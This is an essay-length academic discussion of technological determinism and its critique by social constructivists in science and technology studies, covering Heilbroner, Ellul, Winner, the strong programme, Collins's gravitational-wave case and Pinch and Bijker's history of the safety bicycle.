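# The constructivist turn in science and technology studies and the eclipse of technological determinism

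## What technological determinists claimed before the 1980s

Technological determinism is a family of views that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes the society that uses it. In hard versions, people have little choice about which machines they will have and how they will live with them, while soft versions allow more. In the tradition's most quoted sentence, Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill a society with the industrial capitalist. Economists, historians and sociologists argued for more than a century about how true this was.

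Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make science and technology and how both affect society. In the 1980s, scholars in this field began to explain machines by the social groups that designed, bought and fought over them. Much of their case rested on contingency, the idea that an outcome could have been different given small or social differences earlier on. If a machine's design is contingent, an internal logic of technology cannot fully explain why the machine looks as it does. How much this weakened determinism depends on what the determinists had claimed, and their claims were often more guarded than their reputation suggests.

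### Two theses under one name

In *Marx and the Machine*, a sociologist's rereading of Marx's *Capital*, MacKenzie (1984) separated two theses that people tend to conflate. The internal-logic thesis is that technology develops by a logic of its own and social causes do little to steer it. The impact thesis is that technical change causes social change and is its most important cause. Determinism in the strongest sense requires both, because a technology that society has already shaped cannot be the original cause of social change.

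Neither thesis implies the other. Marx thought that steam-driven factories had transformed their workers' lives, but MacKenzie reads *Capital* as presenting the coming of large-scale machinery as a case of social relations molding technology. On that reading, Marx held the impact thesis without the internal-logic thesis. Someone could also accept only the internal-logic thesis, believing that steam power had to appear once metalworkers were good enough, whoever happened to want it, but doubting that an engine changes a society by itself. This person could point to the small steam device that Hero of Alexandria built in antiquity. Winner (1977) notes in *Autonomous Technology*, a political theorist's study of the fear that technology is out of control, that Hero's device never became more than an interesting toy.

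Marx's aphorism is poor history. MacKenzie cites the medievalist Marc Bloch, whose work suggests that feudal lords tried to suppress hand-mills. They preferred central water mills, where they could collect dues more easily.

### Heilbroner's fixed sequence

The American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) considered the two theses separately in *Do Machines Make History?*. He first asked whether technology develops in a fixed order, and answered that it follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". On this view, no society reaches hydroelectric power before mastering steam, or nuclear power before using electricity. He limited the claim to production technology and to societies that want to develop it.

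Heilbroner gave three grounds for this view. First, inventors working independently often arrive at the same invention at about the same time, as one would expect if they shared a frontier of knowledge. Second, technology seems to advance without leaps. Nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to get power out of atoms in 1700. Third, technology is roughly predictable. Heilbroner guessed that many scientists would be willing to forecast, in general terms, what people would be able to do in twenty-five or even fifty years.

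Heilbroner knew this evidence was thin. He could find no empirical studies of the question and claimed only a prima facie case. The fact that nobody tried to split the atom in 1700 shows that some inventions have to wait for others, but not that technology can develop along only one path. A tree also grows in order, each branch before its twigs, yet it spreads in many directions. Scientists' willingness to make forecasts is weak evidence that the forecasts will come true, and Heilbroner himself pointed his readers to a catalogue of embarrassing misses.

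Heilbroner's better argument concerns constraints. People can hardly build what lies beyond their knowledge, and they also need what he called material competence. Building a working steam engine takes some understanding of steam, but it also takes the ability to cast large iron cylinders accurately, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble getting a piston to fit. A good workshop also needs many other industries to adjust their products to the new machine. This requires specialized trades, which in turn require a large stock of capital that a society accumulates slowly. These constraints explain rather well why the industrial steam engine came so long after Hero's toy, but they may not explain why it had to come.

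Heilbroner was more cautious about the impact thesis. He argued that every technology needs a particular kind of labor force and supervision. Late medieval techniques suited craftsmen who worked varied hours at home or in small shops, while the steam-mill needed operatives who worked in a factory on a strict timetable. But the Soviet Union had much the same technical base as old-fashioned capitalism and called itself socialist, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been nearer the truth had he written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He also passed on a warning from the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan. Engineers liked to say that the typewriter had brought women into offices, yet Japan had women office workers and practically no typewriters.

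Heilbroner therefore settled for "soft determinism", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher William James. He held that a society's level of technology strongly influences how it organizes production but is a much weaker guide to who will govern.

Heilbroner also conceded that societies differ in how much they invent, and that rewards steer invention toward war, farming or industry. Interchangeable parts, for instance, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but caught on in neither country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them, labor was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of one historical epoch, which he called "high capitalism and low socialism". In this epoch, markets spread technical change through society as an impersonal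 force, while the public agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary.

Heilbroner's conclusion is surprising for a determinist. If he is right, technology behaves like an independent force because of a social arrangement, and enough public control would stop it from doing so.

### Ellul's technique and Winner's sleepwalkers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a much bolder claim in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. He wrote about "technique", meaning all the methods, in every field of life, that people have arrived at rationally and that are the most efficient available at a given stage. Technique includes machines, office procedures and methods of persuasion.

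Ellul held that technique now augments itself. In Winner's reconstruction, the argument has three conditions: people nearly everywhere are willing to seek out and adopt new techniques, organized communities of researchers exist in every technical field, and there is a large stock of existing techniques to modify and combine. When all three hold, each discovery prepares the way for the next, and technique as a whole grows at an accelerating rate. It matters little who takes the next step, because any competent person can.

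Ellul did not deny that governments choose which research to fund, as critics often point out. But his claim was about techniques as a whole, and he thought particular choices had no visible effect at that level. He was following the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who had treated the suicide rate as a fact about a society rather than a sum of private decisions. Ellul also thought that choice itself had lost its meaning. Once people accept efficiency as the standard, he argued, the person who "chooses" a method only records which one is most efficient, which a machine could do.

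Winner objected that Ellul treats science and technique as the same thing, ignores the distance between a laboratory result and its practical use, and describes discovery as steady accumulation, where historians find conflict and changes of direction. A more basic worry is that Ellul may have assumed what he claims to have discovered, since anyone who decides at the outset to look only at the aggregate will conclude that individuals don't matter.

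Still, Winner thought that Ellul had noticed something real. In 1974 and 1975 molecular biologists called a moratorium on part of their work with DNA because they feared it was dangerous. The moratorium did not last. The scientists decided that existing safeguards were adequate, and speakers at their meetings repeatedly warned that less scrupulous people would soon be able to do the same research. This is good evidence of strong pressure to continue, but weaker evidence that they had to, since the researchers did stop, and resumed after judging the risks acceptable.

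Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for every version of the idea that technical change has slipped out of human control. He called the idea bizarre on its face and set out to discover why so many intelligent people held it. He did not accept the strongest form of determinism, which he divided into two hypotheses: that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of everything else in it, and that technical change is the single most important source of social change. Very few thinkers had been willing to assert this outright, the anthropologist Leslie White among them. Nobody can prove it either, because nobody can separate the effects of technology from those of climate, religion, markets, politics and other causes, and because societies also shape their tools.

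But Winner also thought it too easy to make this point and stop there. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s the Skolts chose to replace dogsleds and skis with snowmobiles so that they could do the annual roundup in a single operation, and this worked well. However, the herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanized roundups put a strain on pregnant females. Snowmobiles and their upkeep cost cash, so many families sold their animals and eventually gave up herding. A highly egalitarian community became hierarchical almost overnight, and nobody had chosen any of these consequences.

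Winner called the general pattern technological drift. Many innovators, each with a narrow purpose, release technologies that interact in ways none of them foresaw, and society ends up in a state that no one chose. Unlike the internal-logic thesis, drift does not require a fixed sequence, only that no one directs the overall course.

Winner doubted that people keep their own purposes amid technological drift, so they may not even be able to object that the results differ from what they wanted. He called the adjustment of human ends to fit the available means "reverse adaptation." For example, the wish to get around becomes a wish for a car, and then a need for the roads and fuel it requires. In American schools, officials and teachers worried that writing was in decline because the college entrance tests, which computers scored from pencil marks, did not measure it. Schools had begun to aim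 at whatever the test could record, even though the test was supposed to serve education.

By the end of the book, Winner's diagnosis differed from Ellul's. He wrote that "somnambulism (rather than determinism)" characterizes the politics of technology. In his view, people accept without debate new technical systems that will govern their daily lives as firmly as any law, as if the American founders had slept through the constitutional convention of 1787. But he insisted that different political ideals call for different technologies and that citizens could demand them, an idea he developed in later essays. The book therefore already allowed for a good deal of contingency, though readers often group it with the determinists.

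### What should count as determinism

Whether Winner belongs on that shelf depends on the definition. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, brought together thirteen essays on the subject, among them a reprint of Heilbroner's. In another of the essays the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three readings of determinism:

- On the **normative** reading, technology rules when a society lets efficiency and productivity take the place of ethical and political argument. Much of Ellul fits here.
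- On the **nomological** reading (from the Greek for "law"), the laws of nature and the existing state of technology allow only one future course of social change, whatever people happen to want.
- On the **unintended consequences** reading, technology escapes control because its effects outrun anyone's foresight, as they did for the Skolts.

Bimber argued that only the nomological reading should be called technological determinism. The view must be deterministic, meaning that laws rather than human decisions fix the outcome, and technological, meaning that technology is the cause. The normative reading fails because it attributes the outcome to a cultural attitude, which people can change. Unforeseen consequences don't establish determinism either, because people can fail to foresee a future that isn't determined. Nor are such consequences unique to technology. Winner himself quotes a poem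 by Solon of Athens, from the sixth century BC, on how no one can tell where an action will end.

This strict definition of determinism is hard to fault as an account of what the words mean, but few of these writers meet it. White might. Heilbroner comes close when he writes of a single avenue of advance, but he then spends much of his essay on qualifications. Ellul and Winner do not meet it at all. A single case in which people's preferences changed the course of events would refute strict determinism, but almost nobody held that position, and refuting it would not show whether Heilbroner's constraints are real or how common drift is.

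Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, later proposed a more moderate definition. Determinist claims are those that put greater emphasis on technology's tendency to develop autonomously and to shape society. Determinism then becomes a matter of degree. Heilbroner is less of a determinist than Ellul, but more of one than a historian who explains each machine by who paid for it. The definition does not depend on the mechanism Dafoe also proposed, which is military and economic competition.

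From here on, "technological determinism" has this graded sense, which keeps the focus on claims that people made and that evidence could support or weaken. However, a determinist under pressure can always retreat to a slightly weaker emphasis. The remedy is to ask which of the two theses each claim concerns, how strong it is, and over what period it should hold.

A historian might find that one engine design beat another only because its builder had influence at court, and that factories developed differently as a result. This would refute strict determinism, because a social accident would have changed the course of events. On the graded view, the finding would count against the claim that technical merit alone selects the winning design. It would not contradict Heilbroner's claim that neither builder could have made a useful engine before somebody had learned to cast a good iron cylinder.

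## The symmetry principle and its move from science to machines

In the 1980s a group of sociologists refused to explain one engine's success over another by saying that it worked better, as historians often do. They drew on the sociology of scientific knowledge, where researchers had spent the previous decade asking whether a sociologist may explain scientists' beliefs by saying that those beliefs are true.

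### True and false beliefs

Earlier sociologists of science had mostly left the content of science alone. They studied scientists' norms, careers and rewards. In the 1970s David Bloor and his colleagues at the University of Edinburgh proposed to explain scientific knowledge itself, and Bloor named the proposal the "strong programme". Kusch, in *Scientific Realism and Social Epistemology*, quotes its four tenets, which amount to this:

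- **Causality.** The sociologist looks for the conditions that bring beliefs about. Bloor expected other causes to cooperate with the social ones.
- **Impartiality.** True beliefs need explaining as much as false ones, and successes as much as failures.
- **Symmetry.** The same types of cause should explain true and false beliefs.
- **Reflexivity.** The same patterns of explanation should apply to sociology.

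The stock example compares X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen announced in 1895, with N-rays, which the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Many of Blondlot's colleagues reported seeing N-rays too, but the claim was discredited when a visiting American secretly removed a prism from the apparatus and the observers went on reporting the effect. Under the symmetry principle, a sociologist cannot explain the belief in X-rays by the fact that they exist and the belief in N-rays by wishful thinking and national pride. If training, trust and reputation help to explain the belief in N-rays, the sociologist must look for them in the case of X-rays as well.

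The two explanations may still differ in detail. X-rays left photographs that anyone could inspect, while Blondlot's observers had to judge by eye whether a faint spark had brightened. The philosopher Tim Lewens reads Bloor as asking only that both explanations draw on the same family of concepts.

Steven Shapin's study of phrenology in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, which Kusch summarizes, illustrates the method well. Phrenologists believed they could read a person's faculties from the shape of the skull. They were wrong, but they were the first to recognize that the brain's grey and white matter have distinct functions. Shapin explained why the whole doctrine appealed to the rising middle class, without first separating its true parts from its false ones. Phrenology replaced the traditional six mental faculties with about thirty, which made a finer division of labor look natural. Shapin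 did not deny that looking at brains had also influenced the phrenologists.

### Weber's bars and the experimenters' regress

The British sociologist Harry Collins applied this approach to living physicists. His Empirical Programme of Relativism had three stages. The sociologist first shows that a scientific finding is open to more than one interpretation, then describes how scientists settle the argument, and finally connects that settlement to the wider society. Collins worked on live controversies because scientists quickly forget their doubts once they agree.

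His best-known case is Joseph Weber, an American physicist who in the late 1960s claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Weber's detectors were large aluminum bars that a passing wave should make vibrate very slightly. He set up two of them far apart and looked for pulses that reached both at once. He reported about a thousand times more pulses than theory allowed, but six other experiments found none.

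One might expect six failures to settle the matter. Collins argued that on their own they could not, and he called the reason the experimenters' regress. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, restates the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a sensitive detector takes skill that nobody can write down in full, so a detector that registers nothing may simply be a bad one.
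2. To know what a null result means, physicists must therefore know whether the detector is good.
3. The only reliable way to tell is to see whether it gives the right result.
4. The right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth.
5. To find that out, physicists need a good detector, and they are back at the second step.

The regress arises only where people lack an agreed test of whether a device works. Collins also followed a scientist who struggled to copy a powerful gas laser. Everybody agreed on when a laser of this kind was working, because it could vaporize concrete.

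The argument about Weber ended around 1975, and Collins gives much of the credit to the physicist Richard Garwin. Others had published null results hesitantly, since the fault could have been their own. Garwin stated flatly that Weber was wrong, which seemed to encourage others to do the same.

The physicist and historian Allan Franklin thinks the evidence settled the dispute. Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that the critics exchanged data and computer programs and tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data. When they fed pulses of known energy into their bars, their own method detected the pulses but Weber's did not. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced spurious coincidences. He had also reported coincidences between two detectors whose data were recorded four hours apart.

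Collins replies that the test pulses need not have settled the dispute, because Weber could have denied that they resembled gravitational waves. This is true but weak, since someone can nearly always save a claim by giving up another assumption, and the critics still had better reasons than Weber did. Collins is more convincing when he denies ever having called the critics irrational, because their conclusion could be reasonable even if the evidence did not force them to accept it.

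By 2016 Franklin and Collins had largely reconciled. In a joint paper, they agree that the acceptance of scientific results has a social component, and they disagree mainly about historical method and what particular physicists intended. Franklin had relied mostly on publications and Collins on interviews from the time, which may explain part of the quarrel. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) also treats the dispute as both social and evidential. It argues that experiments alone may not have been enough to end the dispute, but that physicists had good grounds for trusting one side more.

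The "society" in this story is just what Collins called the core-set, the few scientists closest to the controversy. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, conceded that nobody had yet carried out the third stage of Collins's programme for contemporary science. The Weber case shows physicists judging one another's competence, but not class or politics shaping physics.

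### From facts to machines

Trevor Pinch had studied physicists, and Wiebe Bijker had studied the history of artifacts. In a joint paper, they proposed treating machines as sociologists already treated facts. They complained that historians of technology wrote mostly about successful innovations. By one count, only nine articles in twenty-five volumes of the journal *Technology and Culture* had dealt with failed ones. These historians tended to treat a machine's success as needing no explanation.

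Pinch and Bijker's example is Bakelite, the early synthetic plastic. Many histories begin with its properties and then describe its success. But for about ten years after Leo Baekeland published the process in 1909, few people recognized it as the marvelous material it later proved to be, and during the First World War its prospects got worse. In 1918 sellers dumped war supplies of phenol, one of its ingredients, on the market, which allowed Bakelite to compete with celluloid on price. They leave open whether Bakelite would have become prominent without that accident.

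Pinch and Bijker also had a theoretical motive. One objection to the sociology of science was that if airplanes fly and radios play, the science behind them may be true and need no sociological explanation. The sociologist Michael Mulkay had answered that false theories can support successful technology, as when the early steam engine drew on the mistaken idea that heat is a fluid. Pinch and Bijker thought this answer left the technology's success unexplained, and they wanted to explain that socially as well.

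The argument that followed was never set out as a proof, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Sociologists should explain successful and failed machines by the same kinds of cause.
2. Whether a machine works is a judgment, and different groups judge by different standards. (To some Victorians the high-wheeled bicycle was a menace, to others a thrill.)
3. A machine comes to count as working because the relevant groups accept it.
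4. An outcome cannot explain the process that produced it.

A machine's working therefore cannot explain its success. Bijker (1990) states in *Do not despair* that a machine's working is the result of its acceptance, not the cause. If he is right, this seriously weakens the internal-logic thesis, which can no longer explain the course of technology by saying that whatever works is kept.

The third premise is the weak one. "Working" can mean that people have judged a machine satisfactory, or that the machine does something, such as carry a load or resist heat. Acceptance may produce the judgment, but it does not usually produce the performance, which is what a determinist would cite. Bakelite's properties, for example, cannot by themselves explain why its fortunes changed after 1918, because they had been much the same in 1909. But the properties still mattered, since cheap phenol would have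 done little for Bakelite if the plastic had crumbled.

A similar difficulty had already come up in the study of science. Robert Millikan believed that electric charge comes in units no smaller than that of the electron, while his rival Felix Ehrenhaft believed that he had found smaller charges. Bloor grants that electrons helped to cause Millikan's belief, but he argues that they cannot explain why the two men disagreed, because electrons were present in both laboratories. Lewens objects with an example in which Jim enters a cave and sees Bigfoot while John sleeps outside. Bigfoot explains why only Jim believes in it, because the two men encountered different parts of the world.

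When two groups disagree about the same bicycle, Bloor's reasoning applies, because a bicycle common to both sides cannot explain why they disagree. But when one design succeeds and another fails, a physical difference between them may well be part of the reason. Symmetry requires the historian to ask how well both the successful and the failed design performed.

### The bridge that falls down

The everyday version of this objection is that a bridge stands or falls whatever anyone thinks of it. Bijker himself gave a good example. On October 16, 1989, he and Pinch drove through Oakland on the Cypress Structure, a double-deck stretch of Interstate 880, and hardly noticed it. An earthquake brought it down the next day.

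Bijker tells the story because the collapse exposed much that drivers had taken for granted. The concrete pillars had vertical steel rods but no spiral rod around them. Some engineers said they had known of the weakness but lacked the money to fix it. So the road was weak partly for political and economic reasons, as a constructivist would expect.

But the road had been accepted about as fully as any structure can be, and it still collapsed. People do decide how strong an earthquake a road should survive, as a defender of Bijker could point out, but their agreement cannot determine whether a given pillar meets that standard.

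Sometimes performance is much harder to see. In March 1991 the US Army put the success rate of its Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds at 96 percent, but by April 1992 it had lowered that estimate to 59 percent. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, was more skeptical. Its report *Operation Desert Storm* cites strong evidence that the target was destroyed in about 9 percent of cases and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. The Army had not collected performance data, so nobody could know the true rate with any precision, and people believed the Patriot was effective before anyone had established that it was.

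These cases suggest a limit on the constructivist claim. A technology's reputation can differ greatly from its performance where failure is hard to detect, as with the Patriot, or where the test comes rarely, as with earthquakes. The two cannot differ much for a laser that is supposed to vaporize concrete. Many technologies that determinists cared about, such as steam engines and power stations, are tested every working day.

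### A rule of method or a claim about the world

Constructivists answer much of this by saying that symmetry was only ever a rule of method. Collins says that in his early work he thought he was proving the physical world to be a social construct. By 1981 he had decided that nobody could prove this. He kept the rule because the explanation "they believe it because it is true" lets the sociologist stop asking questions too soon. He calls this position methodological relativism. Bijker likewise denies that studies like his imply any view about what exists, and Freedman (2005) describes the strong programme as a purely descriptive account of why people hold their beliefs.

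Symmetry is sensible as a rule of method. It leads historians to study the archives of failed companies and stops them from treating the winner as inevitable. However, Pinch and Bijker stated it more strongly than Bloor had. Bloor's first tenet leaves room for causes that are not social, while Pinch and Bijker look for explanations in the social world "rather than in the Natural World".

The modest version also cannot refute determinism, as Bijker wanted it to. He wrote in the same 1990 article that recognizing an artifact's interpretive flexibility, its openness to different meanings for different groups, is "synonymous with refuting technical determinism". But if historians agree in advance to leave a machine's performance out of the explanation, their histories are not evidence that performance didn't matter. Ellul's argument about technique as a whole may have the same flaw. A particular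 finding, such as the role of surplus phenol, could count against determinism, but it would do so no matter which rule had led the historian to it.

### Two controversies that ended

The scientific question that Pinch studied has since been settled. His doctoral thesis, *The development of solar-neutrino astronomy*, examined the years from 1958 to 1978, when physicists were trying to detect neutrinos, particles that the Sun emits. Raymond Davis's detector found only about a third as many as John Bahcall's calculations predicted. McDonald (2018), who shared a Nobel Prize for the solution, recalls that either the experiment or the theory could have been wrong, but that from the start there was also a third possibility, that the neutrinos were changing type on the way to Earth. Davis's detector registered only one type. Some three decades later, an observatory in Canada used heavy water to measure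 the other types as well and found the missing neutrinos, which showed that Davis and Bahcall had both been roughly right.

The data had been open to several interpretations for a generation, and a sociologist in the 1970s could not sensibly have explained anyone's opinion by an answer that nobody yet had. But the argument ended because someone built an instrument that could distinguish between them. The physicists probably could not have agreed on just any answer and made it last.

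On September 14, 2015, detectors with arms four kilometers long, which could record changes in length as small as one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter, picked up a signal from gravitational waves. This did not vindicate Weber, because his critics had been looking for the waves too and had doubted only that he had found them. Collins, who had followed the field for more than forty years, first took the signal for another false alarm. Within days he was convinced that it was "the real thing", and he admits to "wallowing in realism" along with the physicists.

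As a sociologist, though, he still declines to say that people believe in the detection because it was real. He asks why nobody in the mainstream doubts it, though they doubted about half a dozen earlier claims. Part of his answer is that physicists now share assumptions that let them judge a detector by what it finds, much as they could always judge the laser.

Collins can hold both attitudes without contradiction only because he now claims so little. He says that data are not decisive in the short term while some scientists are willing to argue, and that nobody knows whether nature's "hidden hand" forces the conclusions scientists reach in the long term. If the same holds for machines, a symmetrical history can show that a design was open to dispute for ten or twenty years. Heilbroner's claim, however, was about the order in which societies acquire steam, electricity and nuclear power,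 a sequence that takes centuries.

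## Interpretive flexibility and the bicycle

The bicycle is the usual evidence that a machine's design can stay unsettled for ten or twenty years. Most bicycles now have two wheels of similar size and a chain that drives the back one, but Pinch and Bijker argued that inventors had not been working toward this arrangement all along. Their approach, the social construction of technology (SCOT), depends on the concepts of the relevant social group and interpretive flexibility.

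### Groups and meanings

A relevant social group is a set of people who all attach the same meanings to an artifact. It may be an organization, such as an army or a company, or individuals who have never met. To find these groups, a historian first asks whether the artifact means anything to a given set of people. Bicycles meant something to riders, and also to people who hated bicycles. The Reverend L. Meadows White, a Victorian cyclist, complained that people threw stones at him, thrust sticks into his wheels and hurled caps into the machinery, especially in villages where school had just let out.

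The historian then asks whether everyone in a group sees the artifact the same way, and divides the group if they do not. Pinch and Bijker separate women from other cyclists because Victorians did not expect women to mount a high bicycle. They doubt that a history of fluorescent lamps would need women as a separate group. In practice, according to *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, researchers look for people who mention the artifact in the same way. This method is sensible but can miss people who left no record.

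Interpretive flexibility means that different groups see different problems and uses in the same artifact, and that the artifact's design is also open. Pinch and Bijker insist on the second point because the first is nearly always true. A television can be company for a widower and a babysitter for tired parents without any change to its design. Michael Mulkay had remarked that it is easy to show that the meaning of television depends on its social setting, but much harder to show that what counts as a *working* television does too. Pinch and Bijker thought the bicycle met this harder standard, because different interpretations of it led makers to build different machines.

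Interpretive flexibility also differs from uncertainty about performance. In the Patriot dispute, both sides agreed that the missiles were supposed to hit their targets, and better data could have settled how often they did. Two groups can interpret an artifact differently even when they agree about how it behaves. Everybody knew, for example, that the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s threw riders on their heads.

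### From the Ordinary to the safety

This bicycle, later nicknamed the penny-farthing, had a very large front wheel with the pedals fixed directly to it and a small rear wheel. Its standard name was the "Ordinary", but according to Ritchie's doctoral thesis on early cycling, *Bicycle Racing and Recreation*, people adopted that name only in the mid-to-late 1880s, when they needed to distinguish the bicycle from newer machines.

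The typical riders of the high-wheeled bicycle were "young men of means and nerve", among them clerks, schoolmasters and university dons. They rode mainly for sport and wanted speed. The pedals were fixed to the front wheel, so each turn moved the bicycle forward by one wheel circumference, and makers built larger wheels to please these riders. One of the last machines in this line, the Rudge Ordinary of 1892, had a front wheel 56 inches across.

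Women and older men saw mainly an unsafe machine. The rider sat almost directly above the center of the big wheel, so a brick or a large stone could stop the wheel and pitch the rider over the handlebar. Women also faced moral objections, and the tricycle was the respectable machine for them. In 1885 a magazine's advice column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was "not in itself sinful" and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday.

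Makers tried several ways to reduce the danger. Some lowered the front wheel, moved the saddle back and sloped the front fork, as in the Xtraordinary of 1878 and the Facile of 1879. Others put the small wheel in front. In 1879 Harry Lawson brought out the Bicyclette, which had a fairly low front wheel and a chain-driven rear wheel. Pinch and Bijker describe it as ugly and crocodile-like, and it failed commercially.

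The arrangement succeeded a few years later with John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885, which the cycling news site road.cc calls the first truly successful safety bicycle. It had wire-spoked wheels of similar size and a chain to the back wheel. By 1898 people understood "safety bicycle" to mean a low machine with a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tires, without needing these details spelled out. Pinch and Bijker therefore treat the invention of the safety bicycle as a nineteen-year process, from 1879 to 1898, rather than a single event.

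No change of design would have satisfied the boys with the sticks. Pinch and Bijker allow for this by counting legal and moral solutions as well as technical ones. If a woman could not ride in a long skirt, a technical solution might be a different bicycle, and a moral one might be for her neighbors to get used to women in trousers.

Pinch and Bijker say that the concerns of women and older men gave rise to the lower designs, but their evidence that makers had women in mind is weaker than it looks. It comes from a review of an 1890 exhibition, which described the many safeties that makers had adapted for ladies. The exhibition took place eleven years after the Bicyclette and five after the Rover, so the review shows that makers sold the safety to women once it existed, but not that they invented it for them. Women and older men were also not the only people who disliked being thrown. The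 vivid description of the danger that Pinch and Bijker quote comes from a man who had been an enthusiastic rider of the Ordinary.

### Branches instead of a line

Pinch and Bijker argued against a familiar history of the bicycle in which each machine leads to the next until the modern bicycle arrives. This history treats the Bicyclette as an important step and the Xtraordinary and the Facile as amusing mistakes. Pinch and Bijker point out that in the 1880s makers produced some of these supposed mistakes commercially, while the Bicyclette did not sell.

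Their alternative is a "multidirectional" model, in which development alternates between variation and selection. Makers produce variants, and the historian asks why some died out and others survived. For each variant, the historian lists the groups concerned with it, the problems each group saw, and the solutions available for each problem.

The older histories needed correcting. In *The Rise of the Coventry Bicycle Industry*, the geographer Glen Norcliffe (2004) quotes a 1931 history that presents the inventor James Starley as proof that mechanical genius runs in families. Ritchie finds that most histories of cycling trace a steady improvement from primitive machines to the present near-perfect ones and treat sport as a by-product.

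Still, the multidirectional model is more compatible with determinism than it seems. The idea of variation and selection doesn't specify what determines which variants survive. It could be the relative influence of different groups of riders or how well the machines performed. A determinist can accept that the bicycle's development had many branches in 1880 and add that only one of them was ever likely to survive.

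### Could another bicycle have won?

If Pinch and Bijker are to exclude this reply, they need an argument that runs from flexibility to contingency. It goes roughly like this:

1. Different groups saw different problems in the Ordinary.
2. Makers who set out to solve different problems built different machines, so several designs competed at once.
3. Which design won depended on which groups' problems came to matter most.
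4. The balance among the groups could easily have been different.
5. So another design could have won.

*The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), a critical article on the approach, gives a shorter version of the idea, in which technical considerations leave so much room that the resulting design could always have been different.

The bicycle case supports the claims about problems and competing designs fairly well, although the evidence about women is thin. It supports the claim that the balance among groups decided the winner much less. Several designs were on sale in the 1880s, which shows that nobody knew which would win. It doesn't show that each had a serious chance, because one design could have been far more likely to win than the others without anyone knowing it.

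We can test the claim by imagining the bicycle's history without one of the groups. If no woman or older man had ever wanted to cycle, the young sportsmen would still have wanted speed, which gearing can supply without a huge wheel. If the sportsmen had taken up rowing instead, the remaining riders would still have wanted a machine that did not throw them, and the low bicycle met that need too. Princeton's *A Brief History of Human Powered Transportation*, an engineering account, explains that the rider's position made the safety much more stable, while the chain drive let it match the high-wheeler's top speed. The sportsmen did hold out for some years, until air tires made the low machine faster, but the safety's success did not depend on other riders persuading them.

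Sportsmen and cautious riders were in conflict largely because the pedals turned the wheel directly, so a faster bicycle had to be taller and therefore more dangerous. A good chain drive removed most of that conflict. If chain drives had stayed expensive or unreliable, the relative influence of the two groups might well have decided what a bicycle looked like. But that outcome would have depended on the state of metalworking as well as on the groups.

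There is a better case that the *timing* was contingent. Lawson's Bicyclette failed in 1879 and Starley's machine succeeded six years later, although both had a chain to the back wheel. The cycling historian Nick Clayton posed the puzzle in the title of a 1997 talk, "The Quest for Safety: What took so long?", listed in the program of Pedaling History's *8th International Cycle History Conference*. A constructivist might answer that young sportsmen dominated the market and makers followed their taste. Heilbroner would probably have asked whether anyone in 1879 could make a good chain at a reasonable price. The Bicyclette's failure fits both explanations. Makers learned from the tricycle boom of the early 1880s how many women and older people would buy a safer machine, which gave them a strong commercial reason to keep looking for one.

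Norcliffe has a clearer example of chance, but it concerns where people made bicycles. Coventry was a depressed town with struggling watch and ribbon trades. A sewing-machine company there began making velocipedes, the forerunners of the Ordinary, after a manager's nephew brought an order from Paris. By 1880 the town had fourteen cycle makers and was the world's largest center of the industry. Without the nephew, the industry might have grown up somewhere else, but there is little reason to think its bicycles would have looked very different for long.

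### What physics leaves open

Constructivists disagree about how far a machine's physical properties limit the ways social groups can interpret it. In *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology*, the philosopher Philip Brey (1997) distinguishes a strong position from a mild one.

Strong social constructivists apply the symmetry principle strictly, so they never appeal to what a machine is really like. Brey attributes this to their assumptions that the analyst has no independent access to the world, and so cannot judge between rival claims about it, and that the world plays little or no part in settling controversies.

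Mild social constructivists keep the ordinary distinction between the social and the technical. They hold that both social and nonsocial factors shape technology. They also accept that machines have properties and effects, though they usually add that these depend on the social setting.

Brey classes Pinch and Bijker as strong social constructivists, though he acknowledges that the sociologist Sergio Sismondo classified them differently. Pinch and Bijker's stated principles support Brey's classification, but their account of the bicycle supports Sismondo's. The speed of the Ordinary, a high-wheeled bicycle, is an example.

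If the driving wheel has diameter *d*, the pedals turn *n* times a minute, and the wheel turns *g* times for each turn of the pedals, then, provided the tire does not slip, the speed is

*v* = π × *d* × *n* × *g*

On an Ordinary, the gear ratio *g* is 1, so the wheel turns once for each turn of the pedals. At sixty turns a minute, a 56-inch wheel travels about 880 feet a minute, or ten miles an hour. A 28-inch wheel with the same direct drive travels at five miles an hour. To reach twenty miles an hour on the 56-inch wheel, a rider has to pedal at 120 turns a minute.

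There is hardly any interpretive flexibility in how fast a direct-drive bicycle goes at a given pedaling rate. The racing man, the anxious aunt and the boy with the stick may disagree about whether ten miles an hour is splendid or disgraceful, but none of them can reach it on a 28-inch wheel with direct drive at sixty turns a minute. A strong constructivist could reply that people had to decide to value speed and to organize and time races. That is true, and it explains why the bicycle's speed mattered to anyone, but it does not change how fast the bicycle goes.

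Pinch and Bijker rely on this relation themselves. They explain that the sportsmen's interpretation led to larger front wheels because, at a fixed rate of pedaling, the only way to go faster was to enlarge the wheel. This is a good explanation, but it appeals to the actual properties of the machine, which a strong constructivist is committed to avoiding. Without it, nobody could understand why a taste for speed produced tall bicycles rather than some other design.

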